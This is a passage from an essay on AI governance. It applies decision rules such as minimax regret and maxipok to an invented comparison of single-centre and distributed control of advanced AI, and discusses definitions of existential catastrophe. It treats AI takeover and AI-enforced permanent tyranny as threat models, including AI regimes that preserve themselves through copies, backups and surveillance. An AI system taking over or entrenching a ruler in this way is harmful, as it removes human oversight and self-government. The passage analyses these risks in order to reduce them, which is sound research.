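To apply the rule to the invented example, suppose the risk of takeover could be anything from zero to twice the original figure, with every value weighted equally. If "good enough" means a total existential risk of 12% or less, single-centre control meets the standard on 25% of the range and distributed control on 56%, so distributed control is the more robust choice. If the standard is 18%, single-centre control meets it on the whole range and distributed control on only 89%, so the choice still depends on the standard.

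Mogensen and Thorstad defend a fixed line by comparing the rule to an election in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Under plurality voting, each voter supports only their favourite option. If 60% prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if there are two versions of the mixture and its supporters split equally, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Likewise, someone could help single-centre control win by listing distributed control in two slightly different forms.

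Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Supporters of one mixture could also vote for the other, so splitting it would do no harm. This holds only if the standard of acceptability stays the same when the list of options changes. Analysts usually measure success by how close an option comes to the best one available, but Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

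They worry most that the rule may bring back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that an option does well on "most" sets of probabilities, one must decide how much weight to give each set. If those weights are themselves probabilities, one can use them to average the sets into one. In the example above, equal weights over the range from zero to twice the original risk average to the original risk, so the government could have used the original table and maximized expected value.

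Mogensen and Thorstad reply on the rule's behalf that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one of the sets were correct and nobody knew which. But some philosophers think that vague evidence justifies vague beliefs, in which case no single set is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this reply is. It fails if the analyst counts possible futures instead of sets of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. Even if the reply succeeds, the government still has to choose the weights, and more weight on high levels of risk would make single-centre control look better.

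### Avoiding the largest regret

Under minimax regret, one does not need to weight the possibilities at all. The regret of an option in a particular scenario is how much worse it does there than the best option available. If V(a, s) is the value of option a in scenario s, then

regret(a, s) = max V(b, s) − V(a, s)

where b runs over all the options. One finds the largest regret that each option could cause and picks the option for which this is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties*, a climate paper, used this method to compare policies across different models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reports its main result in its full title.

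One attraction of minimax regret is that a scenario in which every option goes badly does not dominate the decision. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that someone who considers only the worst cost might choose an option because of a tiny improvement in one hopeless scenario. This is close to Bostrom's objection to maximin. Minimax regret avoids the problem because the difference between options in such a scenario is small.

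The table applies the rule to the invented example, with free survival worth 1 and every existential catastrophe worth 0. The chance of takeover is a tenth of the original figure in the low-risk scenario and double that figure in the high-risk scenario. The last row adds an invented halt to AI development, which does well if the danger is high but ends in a disorderly race if the danger is low and governments lose patience.

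| Option | Value if risk is low | Value if risk is high | Largest regret without the halt | Largest regret with the halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-centre control | 0.896 | 0.82 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Distributed control | 0.971 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Halt | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | 0.271 |

Adding the halt as an option shifts the smaller maximum regret from distributed control to single-centre control, although nobody chooses the halt and the other two options are unchanged. The halt raises the best achievable value in the high-risk scenario, which increases the regret of both architectures there. Distributed control has the larger regret in that scenario because it does slightly worse.

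Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this. A company bidding for a contract could submit an extra project that it does not expect to win, just to change which other project wins. In AI governance, an advocate of a national project might be able to improve that project's ranking by adding a suitable third proposal to the list.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, interprets the rule more sympathetically. He derives versions of it from basic principles and treats its sensitivity to unchosen options as a sign that the person choosing perceives ambiguity. The derivation shows that the rule is consistent with a coherent set of principles, but it is less help to officials who have to explain why a proposal they rejected changed which option they chose.

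Choosing the scenarios is an even bigger problem. Suppose someone leaves out the halt and adds a third scenario, in which the risk of takeover is four times the original figure. In that scenario, single-centre control is worth 0.74 and distributed control 0.62. The maximum regret of distributed control rises to 0.12, and single-centre control becomes the preferred option, even if the new scenario has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This is a serious weakness for AI, where people cannot even agree on which dangers are realistic.

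### When to plan for the worst

Sunstein (2020), a legal scholar, argues in *Maximin* that choosing the option with the best worst case is generally a terrible idea for regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off. He still thinks it is attractive in four circumstances: when the worst case is fairly likely, when it is so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters, when extreme outcomes are more likely than usual, and under Knightian uncertainty, where people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also support removing the worst case.

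Sunstein returns to Knightian uncertainty in *‘We simply do not know’*. Some economists deny that it exists, arguing that one can always infer a probability from a person's choices. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean they know the odds. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a good basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

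Sunstein's defence of maximin builds on John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when people could not estimate probabilities, cared little about gains above the minimum it guaranteed, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the alternatives might bring. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle, and added that the threats must be realistic. Sunstein objects that if people care little about what they give up, the advice to follow maximin is close to trivial. Removing the worst cases associated with AI would mean giving up enormous gains in money, health and safety.

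Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Under maximin, a government should ban it, but Sunstein thinks it could reasonably accept the possible loss. If the worst case were human extinction and the benefits were modest, a ban would be much easier to justify. This comparison requires a rough idea of how good or bad each outcome is, but not probabilities.

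Sunstein accepts that complete ignorance about probabilities is rare, and that regulators can often name a range. They can then look for a break-even point. On the invented figures, if the risk of takeover under both architectures is multiplied by the same factor, distributed control has less existential risk than single-centre control as long as that factor is below 1.6. At 1.6, the chance of takeover would be 6.4% with a single centre and 14.4% with distributed control, and total existential risk would be 16.4% under both. A government that was confident the factor was below 1.6 could follow maxipok without settling its exact value.

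For the hardest cases, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." This is sensible if the precautions only cost money. But a permanent monopoly on AI, adopted as a precaution, could lead to permanent tyranny, so caution alone is not a reason to guard against the catastrophe the monopoly is meant to prevent rather than against tyranny.

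He also cites experiments in which most people, when asked how to distribute goods, chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. He thinks a similar approach is plausible for risk. A chance constraint has the same structure, except that it limits the probability of catastrophe instead of guaranteeing a minimum income.

### Thresholds in company policies and law

The best-known AI safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds rather than limits on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and requires safeguards when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" for a similar purpose. Under such a policy, a company might assess whether a model could help someone make a biological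 weapon, and then decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of existential catastrophe.

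In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability of a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They argue that, in the long run, regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

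The compromise is reasonable while estimates differ so widely, because testing whether a model can do something is much easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. But capability is only part of the risk, since two architectures could contain equally capable systems and have very different chances of takeover or tyranny. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control, and they note that there is no agreed measure of either.

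Company thresholds also apply to one developer at a time. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 9.6%. To keep the total at 5%, each would have to stay at about 0.5%, and that share would have to shrink whenever another developer joined. A limit on the whole architecture would therefore require somebody with the authority to set and enforce each developer's share, even under distributed control.

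## What counts as an acceptable outcome

Anyone who applies maxipok has to decide which outcomes are OK. In the invented example, that decision can change which architecture ranks first, even if every probability stays the same.

| Outcomes that count as unacceptable | Acceptable under single-centre control | Acceptable under distributed control | Architecture favoured |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Extinction and AI takeover | 96% | 91% | Single-centre |
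| Extinction, takeover and permanent tyranny | 86% | 89% | Distributed |
| Extinction, takeover, permanent tyranny and recoverable catastrophe | 80% | 70% | Single-centre |

Bostrom's definition is closest to the middle row. The bottom row is stricter than any definition of existential catastrophe because it also excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, but few voters would call a disaster that killed 200 million people OK. A government that wanted to exclude such disasters would have to set a minimum size. Under the threshold from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a disaster would have to kill 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Distributed control would still have the higher chance of an acceptable outcome if fewer than about 23% of the recoverable catastrophes in the example were large enough to count.

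The rankings differ because each definition rounds the value of every outcome to 0 or 1. A permanent tyranny is worth 1 in the top row, the same as a free society, and 0 in the middle row, the same as extinction. In the bottom row, a free society that has rebuilt itself after a disaster is also worth 0. A fourth definition could accept tyranny and reject recoverable catastrophe, and single-centre control would then win by 90% to 72%. Distributed control wins under only one of these four definitions.

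Without rounding, the answer depends on how bad each outcome is. If tyranny is worth t and free survival after a recoverable catastrophe is worth w, distributed control is better when

0.13w > 0.10 + 0.08t

If w is 0.9, for example, distributed control is better as long as tyranny is worth less than about 0.21.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which he defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. There are four classes:

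- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it. Civilization might collapse for good, level off, or keep collapsing and recovering.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

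Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation can be specified by purely descriptive criteria, but that flawed realization and subsequent ruination are "defined normatively". A flaw is irremediable if nobody could feasibly fix it later, and dismal if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized. Calling a flaw dismal therefore requires a view about what is valuable. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but people cannot classify some other cases without taking a stand on what democracy requires.

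Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be an existential catastrophe if a small population lived miserably forever in a wrecked ecosystem and never used its great technological powers. More contentiously, he suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might also be an existential catastrophe, whereas some of the writers he cites would regard the transformation itself as the disaster.

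A permanent tyranny that blocks technological progress is a case of permanent stagnation, so it counts as an existential catastrophe however contented the population is. If the ruler lets technology mature, the tyranny counts as one only if the resulting society is dismal. Suppose a dictator gives a vast population long and happy lives but no say in how they are governed. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness might accept this outcome, while someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good future would not. Treating all permanent tyrannies alike, as the middle row of the table does, therefore requires an assumption about whether such an outcome is acceptable.

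Even the top row is less factual than it looks, because by "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include machines. If AI systems killed every human being and then built a civilization, humanity in this sense would not be extinct. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machines did. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a wealthy and capable civilization of machines without consciousness, where arguably nobody exists to enjoy it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves adds that a takeover by AI without feelings need not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings with very good lives.

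One could avoid these complications by defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction alone. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that such a definition has objective criteria. The essay also raises the question of what "intelligent life" means in Bostrom's version if humans die out in a long volcanic winter but chimpanzees survive. Bostrom defines the term in a note as life capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

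Greaves rejects the species definition for two reasons. Humans will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. And if people gradually evolved into a different species, it would be odd to call the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* a disaster. She then reaches a definition based on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but thinks it is too narrow because it excludes cases such as a permanent totalitarian regime.

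Bostrom's classes also create a difficulty for distributed control. In one type of flawed realization, which he calls ephemeral, humanity uses mature technology well at first, but divisions present at the start split it into competing factions. War, economic competition among machines or a wasteful race to settle space might then erode everything of value. He suggests that reaching technological maturity might be the last and best chance to form a singleton, a single agency that can solve global coordination problems.

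Distributed control leads by only three points in the middle row. That lead would disappear if 3 of its 89 points of free survival ended in this kind of decline and none of the free survival under single-centre control did. Bostrom doubts that war between major powers would go on forever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it. But he does not say how likely the other forms of decline are, and it is hard to tell in advance whether a free society is slowly wasting its resources or is only disorganized.

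### Lost potential and lost expected value

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post, quotes his explanation that the definition also allows for the value of animals, the environment and humanity's successors. Another post, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes him as including cases in which a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as very little of the potential is left. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague.

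Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly any event destroys it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a global dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, yet the dictatorship is surely an existential catastrophe.

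Potential might instead mean how well things would probably go if humanity acted as well as it could. This reading also gives the wrong result for a dictatorship, because the dictatorship would end if everyone acted as well as they could. On either reading, permanent tyranny would tend not to count as a catastrophe, and single-centre control would score higher in the invented example, by 96% to 91%.

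The reading Greaves prefers is that potential is simply the expected value of the future. A definition based on lost potential is then equivalent to one that Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, had already proposed, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves restricts this to the expected value of humanity's own future, which she measures against immediate, painless extinction. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

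E(V) − E(V after C) > α × (E(V) − E(V after extinction))

where V is the value of the future and α is a large fraction. She says that α could be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe by what is actually lost. A dictatorship that falls after a century would then never have been one, however hopeless its victims' position seemed. Greaves considers this definition reasonable but notes that it leaves people unsure at the time whether a catastrophe has happened. Oddly, the definition would also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if it set off an unforeseeable chain of events that ended in a permanent tyranny.

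The ranking of architectures depends on which of these definitions is used. Suppose the example's 10% and 2% are the chances that somebody seizes power, and that 40% of such regimes eventually fall and humanity recovers completely. Suppose free survival is worth 1, and extinction and permanent tyranny are worth 0. Before anyone seizes power, the future's expected value is about 0.90 under either architecture. A seizure reduces it to 0.40, a loss of about 56%.

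| What makes a seizure of power an existential catastrophe | Single-centre control | Distributed control | Architecture favoured |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The regime never falls | 90% | 89.8% | Single-centre |
| It destroys more than 50% of expected value | 86% | 89% | Distributed |
| It destroys more than 90% of expected value | 96% | 91% | Single-centre |

The percentages are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe. Two people could agree about every fact and probability and still choose opposite architectures if they used different thresholds, even if both used thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable. This is a serious problem for maxipok, because the threshold is a matter of convention, and it seems wrong for a convention to determine who controls dangerous AI.

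Under the thresholds, a seizure of power that counts as an existential catastrophe still counts as one if the regime later falls. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the fall an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests that a dictatorship followed by an escape would be a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. This describes the history well, but it means that a society could reach an excellent future by a route that maxipok, read this way, counts as a failure.

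Greaves also worries about events that reveal a catastrophe without causing it. In a case she calls Secret Lock-in, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and people outside still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, so a careless version of the definition would count the discovery as the existential catastrophe. To avoid this, she considers what the discovery would cause and ignores what it would indicate, since learning that the regime is permanent does not make it so.

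A similar confusion could arise if inspectors audited a single AI project and found that its director had secretly made the AI loyal to him. The finding would be bad news, but the audit would not have created the danger. Greaves points out that even someone who counted the discovery as a bad outcome would have no good reason to prevent it, since avoiding possible bad news also means giving up possible good news.

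Greaves also considers requiring that the loss be permanent. Suppose a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, even though the damage doesn't last. Greaves thinks the requirement might be useful because the dangers that actually worry people would make the whole future worse. If it were adopted, maxipok would exclude the victims' suffering, as it does other harms.

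*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, argues more broadly that assumptions that began as heuristics have become fixed in the vocabulary and now lead people away from expected value. The criticism seems fair for the choice of how to control advanced AI, because calling an outcome an "existential catastrophe" or "OK" hides how much the ranking depends on where someone drew the line between the two.

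### Would a captured regime last forever?

If permanent tyranny counts as unacceptable, the result depends on how often tyrannies that seem permanent really are. Let r be the share that eventually give way to full recovery, and suppose that a recovered society counts as an OK outcome. The chances of an OK outcome are then

Single-centre control: 86% + 10% × r

Distributed control: 89% + 2% × r

Single-centre control does better if r is above 37.5%. That threshold changes if recovery is more likely under one architecture than the other. Single-centre control would need 30% of its tyrannies to end in recovery if no tyranny under distributed control ever did, and 50% if every tyranny under distributed control did.

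Dictatorships so far have depended on people. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to obey. The main reason to expect a future tyranny to last longer is that AI could take over these people's work. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an AGI given the job of enforcing a constitution could maintain and reproduce that system indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi cite this argument and explain that, unlike a human guardian, such an AI could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and reload an early version to check that its goals had not changed.

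They think some kind of lock-in is reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. They also describe how a temporary dictatorship could become permanent. A dictator might begin with enough support to hold power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrived during those twenty years, the dictator could use it to stay in power forever. A government that ignored regimes it expected to be short-lived could therefore miss the start of a permanent one.

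Settling space might make those in power harder to remove. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are vast, aiming across them is difficult, and the defender could put up clouds of dust. The defender could also threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. The first division of space might therefore last indefinitely, which would protect a tyrant who got there early, but also any free society that reached another star system before the tyrant did.

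One reason to doubt that any regime could be permanent is that an AI enforcing a constitution has to keep learning about the world, and new evidence can change what its instructions require. Suppose its task is to keep the state on the course that best protects the population, and its makers believed this meant one-party rule. If the AI later finds strong evidence that one-party rule harms people, it has a reason to change the government even though its goals are the same. A ruler could prevent this by instructing the AI to maintain one-party rule, or by keeping it from learning certain things. But an AI that cannot learn freely is also worse at noticing threats to the regime.

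The instructions may also become unclear. If the constitution says to obey the ruler, and he makes two digital copies of himself that disagree, the AI will need to know who the ruler is. Reloading an early version of the AI would show how it originally understood "ruler", but that version may have no answer for a case its makers never imagined. The more the world changes, the more often such cases will arise, so a cautious regime might try to prevent change.

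A regime could also fall by chance. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year, it has a 37.5% chance of falling within about 470 years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, reaching 37.5% takes about 470,000 years, which is still short compared with the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. As long as the yearly chance never drops below some fixed level above zero, the regime will almost certainly fall eventually.

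For a regime to last forever, its risk of falling would have to keep shrinking. Suppose its chance of falling is 10% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that it ever falls is then only about 19%, which is too low for single-centre control to be the better option. The pattern is the same as in Thorstad's time of perils, except that here the tyrant has to survive the dangerous period. The technology that MacAskill and Assadi describe makes this plausible, since every copy and every improvement in surveillance could reduce the remaining danger to the regime. Backups give less protection against a mistake in the original design, because every copy would contain it.

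Bostrom similarly argues that the longer the period one considers, the more likely humanity is to leave a plateau of stagnation. It might then move towards technological maturity, or towards collapse and perhaps extinction. This applies in part to tyranny, which could also fall without humanity fully recovering. If every tyranny eventually fell but only one in three falls led to full recovery, r would be 33%, and distributed control would still have a slight advantage.

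MacAskill and Assadi use the term "persistence skepticism" for doubt that anything except extinction has permanent effects. They argue that sceptics of this kind should follow a narrower rule than maxipok and maximize the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. Under this rule, even an AI takeover that killed everyone would be acceptable if the AI carried on a civilization, because humans would have created the AI. In the invented example, tyranny and most kinds of takeover would therefore not count as failures, and the choice would depend on how much of the 4% and the 9% was extinction with no successor civilization.

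None of this gives a figure for r. AI has never run a regime, and the history of human dictatorships is a poor guide because the argument for permanence is that AI would remove the causes of their collapse. A reasonable person could put r above or below 37.5%. How long recovery takes also matters. By Bostrom's definition, a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years and then gave way to full recovery would not be an existential catastrophe, though about 400 generations would have lived under it.

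### Surveillance and renewable mandates

Bostrom warns in a note that monitoring the whole world population could itself create existential risks, and he names two of the four classes he distinguishes, permanent stagnation and flawed realization under a repressive totalitarian regime. In another note, he explains how a regime might use ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains to prevent its own overthrow. Surveillance could therefore prevent one kind of existential catastrophe and make another permanent.

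Suppose that, under distributed control, worldwide surveillance cut the risk of extinction or takeover from 9% to 5% but raised the risk of permanent tyranny from 2% to 7%. If only extinction and takeover are unacceptable, surveillance raises the chance of an OK outcome from 91% to 95%. If permanent tyranny is also unacceptable, surveillance lowers that chance from 89% to 88%.

Watching everyone forever could itself count as an existential catastrophe, even if no tyrant ever takes over the surveillance. Some people would say it drastically reduces what makes life worthwhile. Others would call it an inconvenience and point out that people adapt. Both answers are compatible with Bostrom's definition, because applying it requires a judgement about how much value remains.

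His warning applies "at least in the absence of adequate safeguards", but he does not describe those safeguards in the note. MacAskill and Assadi suggest one that might help, an explicit reauthorization clause. Under such a clause, a law or treaty expires on a fixed date unless its members vote to renew it. They mainly have in mind the rights of digital beings and the use of resources in space, but the founders of an AI project could use the same device. For example, the project's mandate might lapse after ten years unless two-thirds of the founding countries voted to continue it.

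Under an ordinary review clause, an arrangement continues unless its critics win a vote, so its supporters can keep it going by preventing agreement. A reauthorization clause removes that option by requiring supporters to win a vote for the arrangement to continue.

Even when tyranny counts as unacceptable, single-centre control in the invented example would have the better chance of an OK outcome if a reauthorization clause cut its risk of permanent tyranny from 10% to below 7% without raising any other risk. To do that, the clause would have to prevent or eventually reverse more than three in ten of the tyrannies that would otherwise be permanent.

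A treaty clause that ends an AI project's mandate after ten years unless a vote renews it would be more likely to prevent seizures of the project than to reverse them. Somebody who has already seized the project will not give it up because its mandate has expired, so other countries would need some means of enforcing the expiry, such as the kill switches in Forethought's proposal. Ten years between votes may be too long if the project can build a much more capable AI in the meantime and use it to influence or ignore the next vote, much as a dictator can use ten years in power to secure ten more. A safer clause would also require a vote before the project trained or deployed a system well beyond its existing ones.

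Members can also vote to remove the clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That may have been the right decision for nuclear weapons, but it shows that a renewal date does not guarantee that the question will stay open.

Expiry can also be dangerous. If a single project is the only thing preventing a race and its members fail to agree on renewal, they may end up with hurried, badly prepared distributed control. The founders would need to agree in advance on what happens to the model weights, chips and staff if the mandate lapses. Without a plan, members may feel they have to renew every time, which would defeat the purpose of the clause.

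### Who draws the line

Bostrom recommends treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. If people know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, he would count it as an existential risk even if it would not in fact be bad. This precaution is sensible when one option is clearly safe, but less helpful when every option leads to an outcome somebody reasonably regards as ruinous, such as permanent surveillance in one case and endless rivalry in the other.

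A government could weight the two views by probability. Suppose it assigns probability c to the view that permanent tyranny is unacceptable, and 1 − c to the view that some tyrannies would be good enough to count as OK. The chance of an OK outcome is then 96% − 10% × c under single-centre control and 91% − 2% × c under distributed control, so distributed control is ahead only if c is above 62.5%. Bostrom regards how to handle moral uncertainty as an open question. A government that used this method would be close to assigning tyranny a value between 0 and 1.

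The government could ask the public, but the result would depend on how it combined the answers. If 60% of citizens said that a permanent tyranny could never be acceptable and 40% said that a benevolent one could be, a majority vote would make tyranny unacceptable. Distributed control would then have an 89% chance of an acceptable outcome, against 86% for single-centre control. If the government instead weighted each view by its share of citizens, single-centre control would have the higher chance, at 90% against 89.8%.

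Public opinion on these questions is also unsettled. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study, surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British student samples about how they judged human extinction. Participants thought that people should prevent extinction, but they did not think it uniquely bad compared with disasters that nearly wipe out humanity and allow it to recover. Parfit expected most people to think this, and it suggests that many would consider at least the largest recoverable catastrophes unacceptable. It doesn't show that they would also consider a disaster that killed 200 million people unacceptable, since that is far from near-extinction.

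The answers changed with the question, however. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), long-term consequences became the key consideration for most people when they were asked to suppose that the future would be extraordinarily long and good. The summary concludes that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because the question is hard and partly because most people have not thought much about it. A single opinion poll would therefore be a weak basis for a permanent decision. Longer discussion might produce more stable views, but whoever wrote the briefing materials could influence those views.

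If a law referred to "existential risk" without defining it, courts might also have to consider the term's ordinary meaning, which Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter examined in *Ordinary Meaning of Existential Risk* (2022). Lawmakers could avoid this by listing the events they want to prevent. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, but she doubts that it would do much to resolve disagreement. Under an evaluative definition, people agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count, and a descriptive definition would shift that disagreement to how bad the events are.

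A descriptive list still seems better for an agreement between governments. Inspectors could check whether one person controls the AI systems that command the police, or whether any lawful procedure could remove the head of a project, but not whether humanity had lost most of its potential. The list would miss some disasters that nobody foresaw, so the governments would need a way to add to it.

Cremer and Kemp call for democratic decisions about risk, including how to define existential risk. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, they object to defining it by the value that would be lost, because the definition then depends on one group's values. In the 2021 version, they also recommend separating the study of how extinction and global catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society.

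This separation would help in choosing a control architecture. Specialists could estimate the chances of extinction, takeover, tyranny and recoverable catastrophe separately, as in the invented example, instead of adding them into a single figure for existential risk. Elected governments or citizens' assemblies could then decide which outcomes were unacceptable, and everyone could see how that decision changed the ranking. Specialists would still influence the result by choosing the categories, and people not yet born could not take part.

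It also matters when people decide which outcomes are acceptable. If they wait until a single project already holds the most dangerous AI, its leaders will have a strong interest in judging their own continued rule acceptable, and few people will be able to overrule them.

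## Whether one centre or many is likelier to fail

People who agree on which outcomes are acceptable still have to estimate how often each architecture would fail. That estimate depends heavily on how failures combine, because some disasters happen if a single project fails, while others happen only if every safeguard fails at once.

### One failure or all of them

Suppose there are n projects, each with a probability p of failing, and the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough for a disaster, the risk is

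1 − (1 − p)^n

Having more AI projects could raise the risk of AI takeover, since one uncontained system might be enough. If five projects each carry an independent 5% risk, their combined risk is 22.6%, more than four times the risk of one equally careful project.

Seizing power is harder when rivals can block it. Suppose each of the five projects has a 5% chance of falling into the hands of plotters, and a single project that stays out of their hands can stop them. The plotters then need all five, and the risk is

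p^n

That is about 0.00003%, or one in 3.2 million. If they needed only three of the five, it would be about 0.12%.

Extra projects therefore raise the risk of extinction or takeover and lower the risk of permanent tyranny. The next table starts with the invented example's figures for single-centre control, 4% for the first risk and 10% for the second, and adds projects that each carry the same risks.

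| Number of projects | Extinction or takeover | Permanent tyranny | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.0% | 10% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 1% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.01% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 0.001% | 18.5% |

Having two projects is safest on these numbers. The second project removes nine-tenths of the risk of tyranny. Each later project adds more than three percentage points to the risk of takeover, and there is very little risk of tyranny left to remove. Someone who follows maxipok might therefore want a few projects rather than one or many.

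The calculation assumes that the projects are evenly matched. If one is so far ahead that the others cannot stop it, the risk of tyranny stays near 10% however many rivals there are, while the risk of takeover still grows with each added rival.

### Common-cause failure

It also assumes that the projects fail independently, which is hard to believe. They may use the same chips, train their models in the same way and hire the same contractors. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent projects or safeguards fail for the same reason.

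Let c be the probability of the shared cause, which makes every project fail, and let q be the probability that a project fails for reasons of its own if the shared cause does not occur. The two formulas become

Any one failure is enough: 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

All must fail: c + (1 − c)q^n

If a fifth of each project's 5% risk comes from the shared cause, c is 1% and q is about 4%. The table shows the results for five projects.

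| Share of each project's risk that is common | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all five must fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| A fifth | 19% | 1% |
| Half | 14% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between failures lowers the risk of catastrophe when one failure is enough to cause it, because failures bunch together and five takeovers at once are no worse than one. But it raises the risk when every check has to fail. If a shared cause accounts for a fifth of each check's risk of failure, all five are about 32,000 times as likely to fail together, since the plotters now need one piece of luck instead of five.

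In the invented example, a shared fifth keeps the risk of tyranny at 2% or higher, however many projects there are. Two projects are still the safest choice, with a total risk of 9.7%. The example's figures for distributed control, 9% for extinction or takeover and 2% for tyranny, are close to what two or three partly similar projects would produce.

Supporters of distributed control should therefore care at least as much about how different the projects are as about how many exist. If each project has a 5% chance of failing, two fully independent projects have a 0.25% chance of both failing. Five projects have about a 1% chance of all failing, four times as high, if a fifth of each project's risk comes from a shared cause that would make them all fail together.

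### One Western project or several

So far p has not depended on the number of projects, but competition could make each project more careless, and a larger project could attract more skilled thieves. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask how merging Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

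A single project would have no Western competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much. Governments could regulate several projects to limit racing, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can also make companies safer, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

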